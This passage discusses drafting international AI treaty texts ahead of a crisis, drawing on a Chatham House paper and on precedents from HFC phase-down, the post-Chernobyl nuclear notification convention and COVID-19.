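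### Treaty texts prepared for a crisis

Governments can also write a strong agreement before they are ready to sign it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, when nobody will have time to draft an agreement from scratch. Their example is HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. A draft text was ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase the gases down.

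Nuclear safety offers a faster example of a weak document helping to produce a stronger one. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents that could spread radiation across borders. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, negotiators used them to write a binding convention on early notification, which governments adopted that September. The convention only required governments to report accidents.

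Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for a useful draft. States should already agree on its scope and main obligations, they should be able to adapt its parts to the crisis that occurs, and existing bodies should be ready to enforce it. The paper also suggests postponing the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until governments want to bring the treaty into force. The United States and China disagree most on those questions, so postponing them might save less time than it seems to.

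A crisis may also produce very little. Wilkinson and colleagues cite COVID-19 as a warning, because governments quarrelled over the virus's origin, experts became political targets, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. They expect more from a crisis that has a clear cause and harms all major powers about equally. An accident that one country could blame on another's AI might produce sanctions instead of a treaty.

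Drafting takes few resources, and it affects *q* only if a suitable crisis comes. It also gives weak bodies useful work. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments use the UN's Global Dialogue for informal talks on such texts. This would probably not require changing the Dialogue's mandate.
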